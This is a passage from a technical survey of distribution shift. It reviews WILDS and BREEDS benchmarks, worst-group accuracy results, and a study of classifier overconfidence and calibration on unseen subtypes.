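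In the Amazon dataset, a model predicts a star rating from the text of a review, and the groups are the reviewers. No test reviewer appears in training, so by the formal definitions this is domain generalization. Koh and colleagues call it a hybrid because they aim for consistent accuracy across reviewers. They report the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, meaning that a tenth of reviewers fare worse. It was 53.8% for new reviewers, 18.1 points below the average. For reviewers seen in training it was 57.3%, with a similar gap of 17.4 points. Some of this gap is due to chance, since each reviewer has only 75 test reviews. If all reviewers were equally hard to predict, the 10th percentile would still be only 65.4%.

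Py150, the fourth hybrid, has a similar structure. A model completes code from unseen repositories, and only its predictions of class and method names count toward its score.

CORAL and IRM are methods designed for other kinds of shift. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's internal features. IRM penalizes features for which the best linear classifier differs from one domain to the next.

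| Dataset and score | Comparison | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| FMoW, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| PovertyMap, lower correlation | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon, 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |

The comparison column contains two kinds of number. For CivilComments and Amazon, it gives the average accuracy of the same ERM model. For FMoW and PovertyMap, it gives the same score for a second model trained on data that included later years or the test countries. Only the second kind isolates the effect of the training data, so ranking the datasets by the size of the gap makes little sense.

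No method beat ERM on the three hybrids. But this is little evidence of how well Group DRO handles known groups in new proportions, because the methods treated years as the domains on FMoW and countries on PovertyMap. Neither experiment gave extra weight to African images or rural villages.

### Datasets that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues generally admitted a dataset only if the shift made ordinary training substantially worse. One of the datasets they rejected, BDD100K, comes closer to a plain change of proportions than any of the hybrids. It contains photographs taken from cars, and the task was to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses and traffic lights, appear in each. About half of the training images showed daytime scenes, but none of the test images did. Accuracy was slightly higher on the test images (89.7%) than on a held-out sample of the training mix (87.1%).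 They suspect that the task was too easy, because a car's tail lights are enough to show that it is there at night, though drawing an accurate box around it would be harder.

Koh and colleagues found large gaps between groups in New York police records, but the shift did not cause them. The records covered stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and a model had to predict whether the person had one. The threshold was set so that the model found 60% of all weapons. Among the people it flagged, 36.2% of White pedestrians carried a weapon, compared with 13.5% of Black pedestrians. Training on the same number of examples, all from Black pedestrians, gave 13.1% for Black pedestrians. The groups with the worst results were also not rare, since more than 90% of the stops involved Black or Hispanic people.

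Testing on reviews from later years had modest effects for Amazon and Yelp, with losses of at most about 1 and 3 points respectively. The 10th-percentile accuracy across Yelp reviewers was 56.0% whether or not the training data included those reviewers. On ENCODE, a dataset on where proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell, Koh and colleagues did generally find a loss on new cell types. They excluded it partly because training was unstable, some cell types were harder than others, and they couldn't find a model that fitted all the cell types at once.

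Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS the cases where ordinary training held up. This selection suits a benchmark for comparing remedies, since a remedy can only be tested where ordinary training fails. However, it means that the average performance drop across the ten WILDS datasets doesn't estimate how much a typical change in proportions reduces performance. The datasets show that ordinary training can fail badly under realistic shifts, but not how often it does. The same limit applies to Waterbirds, whose designers chose the strength of the misleading correlation themselves.

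### Scores in 2026

Recent papers still use several of these datasets, usually with the same older networks. The worst-group accuracies below come from *ProME*, which took the first three rows from earlier publications:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
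| ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |

*ProME* used a ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet photographs for the two image datasets in its own row, and BERT-base for the comments. ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and BERT from 2018, so the scores are more useful for comparing training methods than for judging what the newest models can do. The earlier rows follow their original protocols, so small differences between rows are unreliable.

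The methods also differ in the information they use. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. DFR freezes a trained network and refits only its last layer, on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. Like DFR, ProME learns its features without group labels, then fits the last layer on validation data that have them. With the same features, ProME reached 92.5% on Waterbirds when the last layer was fit on balanced validation images, but 73.8% when it was fit on balanced training images, where the smallest group has 56 examples. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 examples, the difference was only 1.8 points.

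Progress on Waterbirds has nearly stopped, with less than two points separating Group DRO and ProME. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* omits the dataset from its experiments for that reason and because of its labelling errors and tiny minority group. A good score still depends on the set-up. Across the experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training ranged from 20% to 84%, while the averages for methods designed to protect rare groups ranged from 63% to 95%.

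CivilComments leaves more room for improvement. ProME's 78.7% is 8.7 points above the best result in the original WILDS paper. Ravuru and Srivastava reached 71.8% with BERT and 72.1% with RoBERTa on the WILDS test split. They grouped the retraining data by automatically discovered text patterns instead of demographic labels. Under ordinary training, RoBERTa did worse than BERT on the worst group, at 55.7% compared with 59.0%. RoBERTa had relied on fewer shortcuts in MultiNLI, so a model that avoids one misleading correlation can still rely on another.

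FMoW gets less attention in this line of work. *ProME* and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* test on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and coloured digits. *SAGE* (2026) tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and a third image dataset, MetaShift. Wizwand's page of published scores, *Satellite Image Classification on FMoW WILDS*, lists a highest worst-region accuracy of 42.8%, for DFR in December 2024, but doesn't give the pretraining. That is below the 48.6% that Koh and colleagues got from ordinary training once half of the images came from the later years.

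## The second definition: unseen kinds within a known class

Every formula for frequency shift needs at least a few training examples of each test group. In the BREEDS sense of subpopulation shift, the training data contain no examples of the test groups. The label connects the test data to the training data instead, because each unseen kind belongs to a class that the model already predicts.

### Seen and unseen subtypes

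Su and colleagues give the most exact definition. Take a list of K subtypes and a function g that assigns each one to one of J superclasses, so that g(poodle) = dog. Divide the subtypes into a set S of seen ones and a set U of unseen ones, so that each subtype is in exactly one of the two. Their Definition 1 requires

g(S) = g(U) = {1, …, J}

Every superclass has at least one seen subtype and at least one unseen subtype, so K is at least 2J. The model trains only on images of subtypes in S and always predicts the superclass, whether the test image's subtype is seen or unseen.

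The first half of the condition, that g(S) includes every superclass, gives the model training images for each of its labels. The second half, that g(U) also includes every superclass, makes it possible to compare seen and unseen accuracy for each one, but the task would still make sense without it. The Dalmatian example fails the second half because the cats are the same in training and test, so U contains no cats. Adding a new breed of cat to the test set would fix that. The idea of an unseen kind within a known class requires only that every superclass in g(U) also be in g(S).

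The definition does not mention proportions. It also sets no limit on how much an unseen subtype may differ from the seen ones.

"Unseen" applies to every stage of development. Su and colleagues do not allow images from U to be used for learning features, training the classifier or choosing between models. They allow them for calibration in only one experiment, which they label an exception. This rule is easy to break with tasks made from ImageNet, the photograph collection that many vision models first train on. A network pretrained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes has already learned from labelled pictures of every subtype in the BREEDS test sets, so fine-tuning it on a BREEDS training set and then testing it would not test it on unseen subtypes. In their main experiments, Su and colleagues start from random parameters.

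### From an appendix to a benchmark

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) described an early form of the idea in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. They wanted to test classifiers on undamaged images that keep the basic structure of a class but vary its superficial features, such as images of known objects in new styles or of unfamiliar animal species.

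Their replacement for that paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), includes a narrower test, called "subtype robustness", in Appendix G. The argument for the test is that people can recognize an unfamiliar species of bird as a bird, and a classifier that has learned what birds have in common should be able to do the same.

Hendrycks and Dietterich hand-picked 25 broad types from ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection that includes the usual 1,000 classes (ImageNet-1K). The types included bird, fungus, footwear and vehicle. Subtypes in ImageNet-1K counted as seen, and the rest as unseen. The researchers took classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, refitted the last layer on the seen subtypes to predict the broad type, and measured accuracy on both sets. Every classifier was noticeably less accurate on the unseen subtypes.

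That result has a weakness, because the split between seen and unseen kinds came from an earlier choice of 1,000 classes that was not random. If that choice favoured kinds that are easy to recognise, the unseen kinds would be harder even for a classifier trained on both. The choice also left some broad types with far more seen subtypes than others. In a test that Su and colleagues built on the same plan, with 383 seen and 3,872 unseen subtypes, dogs have 117 seen subtypes and fungi have few.

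In the published version of *BREEDS*, Santurkar and colleagues credit the appendix and note that the additional ImageNet classes were no longer publicly available. Their method uses only the 1,000 standard classes and randomly assigns subtypes to the two sets.

### How to build a BREEDS task

The method treats each ImageNet class as a subtype and groups the classes into superclasses. It needs no new photographs or image labels. A picture already labeled "papillon" can serve as a picture of a dog once someone has recorded that papillons are dogs.

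ImageNet comes with such a record, because its classes belong to WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. But Santurkar and colleagues found three problems with using WordNet for object recognition:

- Some of its categories are abstract. An umbrella and a roof are both "coverings", though they look nothing alike.
- Its level of detail varies. The part of the hierarchy under "dog" is 25 times as large as the part under "cat", so two categories at the same depth can differ greatly in breadth.
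- A word can have more than one parent, which makes superclasses overlap. When Huh, Agrawal and Efros derived superclasses from WordNet by clustering, "covering" and "commodity" ended up with 49 ImageNet classes in common.

The team therefore edited the hierarchy by hand. They grouped categories by appearance instead of function and put categories of similar breadth at the same depth. To do this, they deleted abstract categories, merged redundant levels, added levels where a branch was too shallow, and attached orphaned categories to new parents. They also removed ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere. Every category in the edited hierarchy has a single parent.

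The remaining steps are automatic:

1. Choose a depth below the root category, "entity", and optionally a single branch, such as living things.
2. Take every category at that depth as a superclass, with the ImageNet classes below it as its subtypes.
3. Drop superclasses with too few subtypes, and draw the same number of subtypes at random from each of the others.
4. Split each superclass's subtypes at random into two equal halves, one for training (the source) and one for testing (the target).
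5. Label every image with its superclass.

Santurkar and colleagues built four tasks this way. The number in each name is the number of superclasses.

| Task | Depth | Subtypes per superclass | Subtypes in total | Example of source → target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 3 | 20 | 260 | Bird: king penguin, quail → albatross, goose |
| Entity-30 | 4 | 8 | 240 | Fruit: strawberry, pineapple → acorn, buckeye |
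| Living-17 | 5 | 4 | 68 | Dog: bloodhound, Pekinese → Great Pyrenees, papillon |
| Non-living-26 | 5 | 4 | 104 | Timepiece: digital watch, stopwatch → parking meter, digital clock |

For each subtype, the team kept ImageNet's own division into training and validation images. Researchers can therefore test a model trained on the source separately on new pictures of the seen subtypes and on pictures of the unseen subtypes. All the pictures come from ImageNet, so differences in how they were collected should have little effect on the comparison.

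At greater depth, superclasses are narrower and their unseen kinds are closer to the seen ones. Comparing accuracy across the four tasks doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, though, because the number of classes and the number of training images per class also change, as Santurkar and colleagues point out.

The random split improves on the appendix, since neither half should be harder than the other on average. Within a single superclass, however, one half can still be harder. The four subtypes of a Living-17 superclass can be divided into a source pair and a target pair in only six ways, so accuracy on unseen dogs depends heavily on which two breeds the draw put in the target.

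Santurkar and colleagues also tried two non-random splits: an easier one, in which source and target subtypes share a parent in the hierarchy, and a harder one, in which they are far apart. On Entity-13 and Entity-30, accuracy on the unseen subtypes was considerably lower with the harder split, while accuracy on the seen ones hardly changed. The documentation for their software, *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, lists all three kinds of split as settings. All three satisfy Definition 1, so a score on unseen subtypes means little without a list of the subtypes used.

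Even within one random split, some target subclasses are closer to the source subclasses than others. The source mammals in Entity-13 include the Samoyed, the Norwegian elkhound and the Irish wolfhound. The target mammals include the English setter, which is closely related to these dogs, and the armadillo, which has no close relatives among the source mammals.

### Where an unseen kind ends

A classifier of dogs and cats that has only seen poodles and terriers as dogs could fail on several unfamiliar pictures, for different reasons:

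| Test picture | Is the right answer on the list? | Did training include this kind? | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Dalmatian | Yes | No | Unseen subtype |
| A horse | No | No | New class |
| A blurred poodle | Yes | Yes | Corruption |
| A poodle from another camera | Yes | Yes | New data source |

The horse has no correct label, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong. Researchers study such inputs in out-of-distribution detection, where the system should flag the picture instead of classifying it, and in zero-shot learning, where it should use a description to name the new class. But whether the horse is a new class depends on the list of labels. If the labels were "animal" and "vehicle", and the training animals were poodles and terriers, the horse would be an unseen kind of animal.

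In the blurred picture, the breed is familiar and only the image quality has changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 paper is mainly about such damage, and its appendix on subtypes is titled "A separate type of robustness". A blurred Dalmatian would combine the two shifts, so it would be impossible to tell from a wrong answer alone which one caused the error.

The poodle from another camera is the hardest case to classify. Under Definition 1 it is a seen subtype, because a new camera doesn't change the kind of dog. Santurkar and colleagues also list differences between data sources as a separate type of shift. But their introductory examples of unseen subpopulations are unexpected weather for a self-driving car and different diagnostic set-ups in medicine. They also suggest applying their method to product reviews split by brand and to driving scenes split by location. In this broader sense,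 any property can define a subpopulation, so a poodle from a new camera would belong to an unseen one. The four tasks they built all fit the narrower definition.

### The same structure in WILDS

If each subtype is a group in the WILDS notation, then D_train is S and D_test is U. These sets share no subtypes, which is the condition Koh and colleagues set for domain generalization. Santurkar and colleagues accept this classification in the published version of their paper, writing that their benchmarks "can be viewed as an instance of domain generalization". They add that other benchmarks for that problem usually change the style of the image, for example from cartoons to drawings, while theirs use only photographs.

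*Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* places the same structure in a third category, domain adaptation. Domain adaptation usually means adjusting a model with some data from the new domain, but this paper uses no such data.

BREEDS fits the WILDS definition of domain generalization, but it differs from most of the WILDS datasets of that type because its domains determine the label. Each breed belongs to exactly one superclass, so y = g(d), whereas a hospital supplies tissue slides both with and without tumours. CORAL makes a network's features more alike across domains, which is reasonable for hospitals. If the domains were breeds, it would push the features of poodles toward those of Siamese cats and weaken the distinction that the classifier needs. A method designed for hospitals or cameras may therefore not work on BREEDS without changes.

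### Is a frequency shift just a milder version?

In their footnote on frequency shifts, Santurkar and colleagues call them "milder". Whether this is right depends on what "milder" measures.

In a BREEDS task, all the weight moves from seen subtypes to unseen ones, so the total variation distance between the two sets of subtype proportions is 1, the largest possible value. Any overlap between them would make the distance smaller.

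An unseen kind doesn't always reduce accuracy more than a change in proportions does. The example classifier scores 96.6% on its training mix of dogs but only 70% on a test of terriers alone, which is a frequency shift. If it recognised 95% of Dalmatians, a breed absent from training, testing it on them alone would lower accuracy by only 1.6 points. In Su and colleagues' test on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, unseen species reduced accuracy by 7 to 13 points. The gap between two Waterbirds groups that both occurred in training was about 41 points. These results come from different tasks and models, so they show only that frequency shifts can be severe, not that they are generally worse.

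The footnote also omits that a developer can estimate a model's accuracy on a rare kind by drawing a large enough sample from the training distribution, but can't do this for a kind that is absent from it. If Dalmatians made up 0.1% of that distribution, a sample of 1,000 dogs would contain about one, too few to estimate accuracy. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 100, enough for a fair estimate. If their share were exactly zero, a sample of any size would contain none.

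### Why reweighting fails

Reweighting by q_test(d) / q_train(d) works for a frequency shift because the training data include every test group. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examines cases where the test distribution extends beyond the support of the training distribution, such as when some subclasses of a class are missing from training.

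They proved that the weighted training risk is then lower than the test risk for every classifier. The proof splits the test risk in two:

R_test = (risk from seen kinds) + (risk from unseen kinds)

Weighting the training examples recovers the first term, but no training example contributes to the second. The second term is positive for any loss that is always above zero, such as the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers.

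Suppose the dogs in a test set are 45% poodles, 45% terriers and 10% Dalmatians. The example classifier gets 2% of poodles and 30% of terriers wrong, so the recoverable part of its error rate on dogs is 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 30 = 14.4%. The Dalmatians add between 0 and 10 points, so the true error rate is between 14.4% and 24.4%. This range can still be useful if the unseen share is small, but if all the dogs are Dalmatians, it runs from 0% to 100%.

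Training with these weights can do harm. In the original Dalmatian example, the test contains no poodles or terriers, so every training dog gets a weight of zero, while the cats keep a weight of one. A classifier that always answers "cat" then has a perfect weighted score but gets every Dalmatian wrong. In the four BREEDS tasks, where all the subtypes change, every training example gets a weight of zero. The weighted error is then zero for every classifier, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Fang and colleagues do not cover this extreme, since the training and test supports at least partly overlap in all four of their cases.

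Their own remedy requires a small labelled sample from the test distribution. An algorithm sorts this sample into examples that resemble the training data and examples that don't. The method uses the first group to set the weights and adds the second directly to the training data. This is sensible if someone can collect and label a few Dalmatians. But Dalmatians are then a seen subtype, so Definition 1 no longer describes the problem.

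### The assumption that takes its place

Without examples of the unseen kinds, a developer has to assume that features shared by the seen kinds also identify the unseen ones. One way to make this precise is in terms of φ(x), a set of features of an image x, such as the shape of the muzzle and ears. The assumption is then that images with the same φ(x) have the same chance of being a dog, whether or not their breed occurred in training, and that the values of φ(x) found in unseen breeds also occur in the training data. If both conditions hold, the training data covers these features of Dalmatians even though it contains no Dalmatians.

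Training data cannot confirm this assumption. In an experiment by Fang and colleagues, red and blue points fill a grid of four squares, and the training data cover only the two on the left. In one version, the boundary learned there also separates the colours on the right, and ordinary reweighting does well. In another version, reweighting fails completely. Data from the left squares alone do not show whether the boundary will work on the right.

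The assumption can fail for two reasons. First, the pictures may contain no feature that the seen and unseen kinds share and other classes lack. The grouping is then at fault, and no classifier could be expected to succeed. Second, such a feature may exist, but the classifier may have relied on something else, such as a poodle's curly coat.

Some BREEDS groupings make the first explanation plausible, even after the repairs to WordNet. In Non-living-26, a model is trained on digital watches and stopwatches as timepieces, then has to put parking meters in the same class. In Entity-30, the training examples of footwear include clogs and running shoes, but the test examples include knee pads, which a model could misclassify even if it has learned what footwear is.

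### The human baseline

A low score on unseen subtypes counts against a classifier only if the task is possible from the pictures, so Santurkar and colleagues measured how well people did on the same task. Without such evidence, an arbitrary set of categories could satisfy Definition 1, and a low score might only show that the categories made no visual sense.

They recruited annotators through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each annotator saw two unnamed groups of 20 source pictures, one group from each of two superclasses, and then assigned each of 12 new pictures to one of the groups. The team randomly paired each superclass with three others and used three annotators per task. They hid the names so that annotators would rely on the pictures instead of on what they knew about the categories.

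In one comparison, the new pictures came from the seen subtypes, which gave a baseline without shift. In the other, the superclasses came from the earlier clustering of the unedited WordNet.

The annotators lost only a little accuracy on unseen subtypes. For Entity-30 and Living-17, the difference was within the confidence interval. They also did better on the BREEDS superclasses than on the WordNet ones, even without a shift, which suggests that the manual repairs made the categories more visually coherent. On the same two-way choices, the best network was more accurate than the annotators on seen subtypes and less accurate on unseen ones.

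This is good evidence that the groupings mostly make visual sense, but weaker evidence that someone could learn them from the source pictures alone. A person who sees a group of bloodhounds and Pekinese will probably think "dogs" and may already know that a papillon is a dog, in which case the papillon is not an unseen subtype for them. A fairer comparison would use categories that the annotators had never seen, such as invented objects.

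The two-way format also makes the task easier. In the full Living-17 task, a classifier has to choose among all 17 superclasses at once, including separate ones for dogs, wolves and foxes. Here, dogs were paired with only three of the other 16 superclasses, chosen at random, so the alternatives would usually have been animals that look quite different, such as crabs or butterflies. The network was given the same two-way test, so comparing it with the annotators is fair in that respect. But the study does not establish how well people would do on the full 17-way task, which published accuracy figures normally describe.

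## How classifiers behave on unseen kinds

People sorted pictures of unseen kinds almost as well as pictures of seen ones. Neural networks do not. Santurkar and colleagues trained six networks on the seen subtypes of each BREEDS task, then tested them on new pictures of both seen and unseen subtypes. In most cases, accuracy fell by more than 30%. ResNet-50 gave these results:

| Task | Accuracy, seen subtypes | Accuracy, unseen subtypes | Share of accuracy kept |
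|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 68% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 57% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 63% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 47% |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 came within two percentage points of all these accuracies. Random guessing on Non-living-26 would be right about 4% of the time, so even there the network had learned a lot that carried over to new kinds.

The networks were about equally accurate on every superclass when tested on subtypes seen in training, but their accuracy on unseen subtypes varied widely between superclasses. Some superclasses may be broader than others, or the networks may have relied on less dependable features for some of them. Santurkar and colleagues mention both explanations without choosing between them.

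Networks that were more accurate on seen subtypes usually kept a larger share of that accuracy on unseen ones. Better architectures therefore did not improve accuracy only by fitting the training subtypes more closely.

### Accuracy falls much further than confidence

These measurements date from 2020 and cover only accuracy. In August 2026, Su and colleagues published a larger study that also measured confidence, the probability a classifier gives to the class it picks. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

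The experiments used five architectures: AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-T. Each network started from random parameters and learned to predict the superclass. The datasets were ImageNet-25 (an adaptation of Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 test), two BREEDS tasks, the wildlife photographs of iNaturalist and the small images of CIFAR-100. For iNaturalist, the superclasses are 25 biological orders and the subtypes are species. Only AlexNet and ResNet-18 were trained on CIFAR-100, so there are 22 combinations of network and dataset.

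The table gives the results for ResNet-50, or for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Each arrow leads from seen to unseen subtypes.

| Dataset | Number of subtypes, seen / unseen | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 383 / 3,872 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 34 / 34 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 52 / 52 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
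| iNaturalist | 3,427 / 3,427 | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60 / 40 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | 6.2 → 33.8 |

On Living-17, the network's accuracy fell by 32 points on the unseen animals, to 57%, but its average confidence fell by only 9 points, to about 84%. Its confidence therefore overstated its accuracy by about 27 points.

The last column is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, Su and colleagues sorted the predictions by confidence into 15 bins of equal width and compared accuracy with mean confidence in each:

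ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the ECE equals overall mean confidence minus overall accuracy. For the unseen animals in Living-17, that difference is 84.4 − 56.8 = 27.6 points, which matches the measured ECE, so the error there is almost entirely overconfidence.

Su and colleagues call the rise in ECE from seen to unseen subtypes the calibration gap. It ranged from 5 to 28 points across all 22 combinations. Binning can distort ECE because many predictions fall in the top bin, but switching to bins with equal numbers of predictions changed the gap by at most 0.7 points. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, which don't use bins, also got worse in every combination. Each reported figure comes from a single training run, though a second run with different starting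 parameters gave similar gaps.

The new data only partly support the link between a classifier's accuracy on seen subtypes and the share of that accuracy it keeps on unseen ones. On Living-17, ViT-B/16 had the lowest seen accuracy (79.8%) and kept the smallest share (53%), while ResNet-18 had the highest (90.1%) and kept the largest (68%). On iNaturalist, however, AlexNet kept the largest share (89%), although its seen accuracy was only 68.6%.

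ViT-B/16 also had the largest calibration gap on ImageNet-25 and one of the two BREEDS tasks, and nearly the largest on the other. These results are weak evidence about vision transformers in ordinary use, since developers usually pretrain them on far more than the 39,780 training pictures in Living-17.

Confidence was also less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones on unseen kinds. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, ResNet-50 was more confident in the correct one 93% of the time on the seen animals of Living-17, but only 75% of the time on the unseen animals. If confidence carried no information, the figure would be 50%. The drop was similar on ImageNet-25, Non-living-26 and CIFAR-100, but only about 5 points on iNaturalist. A system that passes its least confident cases to a person would therefore miss more of its errors on unseen kinds.

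### Damaged pictures lower confidence more

Su and colleagues tested whether a network becomes overconfident whenever it loses accuracy. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, which include blur and noise, to test pictures of seen subtypes at five levels of severity. For each corruption, they interpolated between the levels to estimate the severity at which ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on unseen subtypes. They then compared how much confidence it lost in the two cases.

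| Dataset | Confidence lost to corruption (points) | Confidence lost on unseen subtypes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living-17 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Non-living-26 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | 17.3 | 9.9 |

Corruption lowered confidence more than unseen kinds did on every dataset, so the loss of accuracy alone doesn't explain how far confidence fell. A photograph of a papillon is as sharp and well lit as one of a bloodhound, and little in the network's output marks the papillon as unusual.

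Corruption also left the network overconfident. On Living-17, it lowered accuracy by about 32 points but confidence by only 19, so the two kinds of shift differ in degree. The iNaturalist comparison is also weaker than the others because it uses only three corruptions. Most of the other corruptions, even at their mildest setting, lowered accuracy more than the unseen species did.

### Rescaling confidence and flagging new kinds

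Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides a network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the confidence but never changes which class has the highest probability. Su and colleagues chose T on held-out pictures of seen subtypes, since a developer would have no pictures of unseen ones.

Temperature scaling worked well for seen subtypes, leaving ResNet-50 with a calibration error of at most 2.2 points on the four larger datasets. For unseen subtypes, the error fell from 27.6 to 19.6 points on Living-17, from 21.7 to 17.8 on ImageNet-25 and from 19.3 to 8.3 on iNaturalist. Vector scaling, a more flexible correction, did worse than temperature scaling on the unseen subtypes of both BREEDS tasks (an error of about 25 points, compared with about 19), possibly because it fitted the seen subtypes too closely.

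As a diagnostic, the team also chose T using labelled pictures of the unseen subtypes. The best values were between about 2 and 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for seen subtypes. These higher values cut the error on unseen subtypes to between 2 and 5 points but raised it on seen subtypes to about 10 points. Using a different T for each group would require a way to tell which pictures show unseen subtypes.

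Su and colleagues tried three standard scores for detecting pictures of unseen subtypes. Two, the network's confidence and the related energy score, are computed from the network's outputs. The third, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a picture's internal features lie from the average features of the nearest class. The team measured how often each score rated a picture of an unseen subtype as more novel than a picture of a seen one.

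For ResNet-50, the two output scores got this right 70% to 74% of the time on ImageNet-25 and the BREEDS tasks, and 56% of the time on iNaturalist. The Mahalanobis distance was slightly worse than chance, at 45% to 47%. A confidence threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the seen pictures flagged only 12% to 16% of the unseen ones on the first three datasets and 6% on iNaturalist.

Poor detection is a problem when accuracy on the undetected pictures is 30 points lower, but it isn't a fault in itself. A network that had fully learned what dogs have in common might represent a Dalmatian much as it does a poodle, and no one would need to flag the picture.

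### More kinds in training, smaller losses

Accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist, compared with 29 to 40 on the other four datasets. One likely reason is the number of subtypes in training. Each BREEDS network in this study was trained on two subtypes per superclass. The iNaturalist networks were trained on 3,427 species in 25 orders, or about 137 per order, so an unseen species was more likely to resemble one in the training set.

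ImageNet-25 allows a comparison within one dataset, because its superclasses have anywhere from 1 to 117 seen subtypes. These are some of the results for ResNet-50:

| Superclass | Seen subtypes | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus | 1 | 70.9% | 17.3% |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% | 19.3% |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% |
| Footwear | 4 | 86.7% | 59.7% |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3% | 49.7% |
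| Fish | 11 | 94.3% | 81.3% |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% | 91.3% |
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% |

Overconfidence on unseen subtypes tended to be higher in superclasses with fewer seen subtypes (rank correlation −0.82 across all 25). Seen accuracy did not help predict overconfidence after accounting for the number of seen subtypes. That number is only a rough guide for any single class. Vegetables and fish both had 11 seen subtypes, but their unseen accuracies were more than 30 points apart. The 5.3% for big cats may partly be due to the separate label "cat", which is a plausible wrong answer for an unfamiliar big cat.

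A class with more subtypes in ImageNet usually has more training pictures as well, so the correlation can't show which of the two helps. Su and colleagues separated them by varying the number of seen subtypes per superclass from one to four while keeping the number of pictures per superclass fixed:

| Seen subtypes per superclass | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
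| 1 | 79.8% | 26.1% | 30.6 points |
| 2 | 85.2% | 35.9% | 28.9 points |
| 3 | 85.6% | 44.4% | 23.8 points |
| 4 | 85.8% | 45.8% | 22.6 points |

Accuracy on unseen breeds rose by almost 20 points when the same number of pictures covered more breeds. This is a good reason for someone with a fixed labelling budget to photograph more breeds rather than take more photographs of each.

Five of the 25 superclasses have fewer than four seen subtypes, so the four-subtype setting can't fully apply to them. Going from three subtypes to four added little, and the experiment doesn't indicate how far the improvement would continue. Even with four subtypes, accuracy was 40 points lower on unseen subtypes than on seen ones.

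### What pretraining does to "unseen"

All of these networks started from random parameters, so a subtype was unseen if it was missing from the training set. Developers usually start from a network pretrained on a much larger dataset, and a subtype is then unseen only if it is missing from both datasets. Networks pretrained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes therefore can't be used to test unseen subtypes in the BREEDS tasks.

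Su and colleagues ran their one experiment with ImageNet pretraining on ImageNet-25. This problem doesn't arise there in the same way, because the unseen subtypes all lie outside the standard classes used in pretraining. The team kept the pretrained ResNet-50's features fixed and trained a new final layer to predict the superclass.

| Gap between seen and unseen subtypes | Random start | ImageNet pretraining |
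|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30.3 points | 28.0 points |
| Confidence | 11.2 points | 14.5 points |
| Calibration error | 19.2 points | 12.8 points |

With pretrained features, the calibration gap shrank by a third, mostly because confidence fell further on unseen subtypes, but the accuracy gap hardly changed. Unseen subtypes also became easier to detect. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a picture of an unseen subtype as more novel than one of a seen subtype 75% of the time, up from 45%. Pretraining had taught this network to tell subtypes apart, while the other network had learned only the 25 broad labels, which did not require it to distinguish breeds of dog.

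The two networks differ in their starting parameters and in which layers were trained on the task, all of them in one network and only the last in the other. In a separate experiment on the BREEDS tasks, Su and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on the seen subtypes, froze its features and fitted a new final layer. The calibration gap changed by less than half a point, which suggests that freezing matters little. They did not repeat that check for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, so freezing could still account for some of the improvement there.

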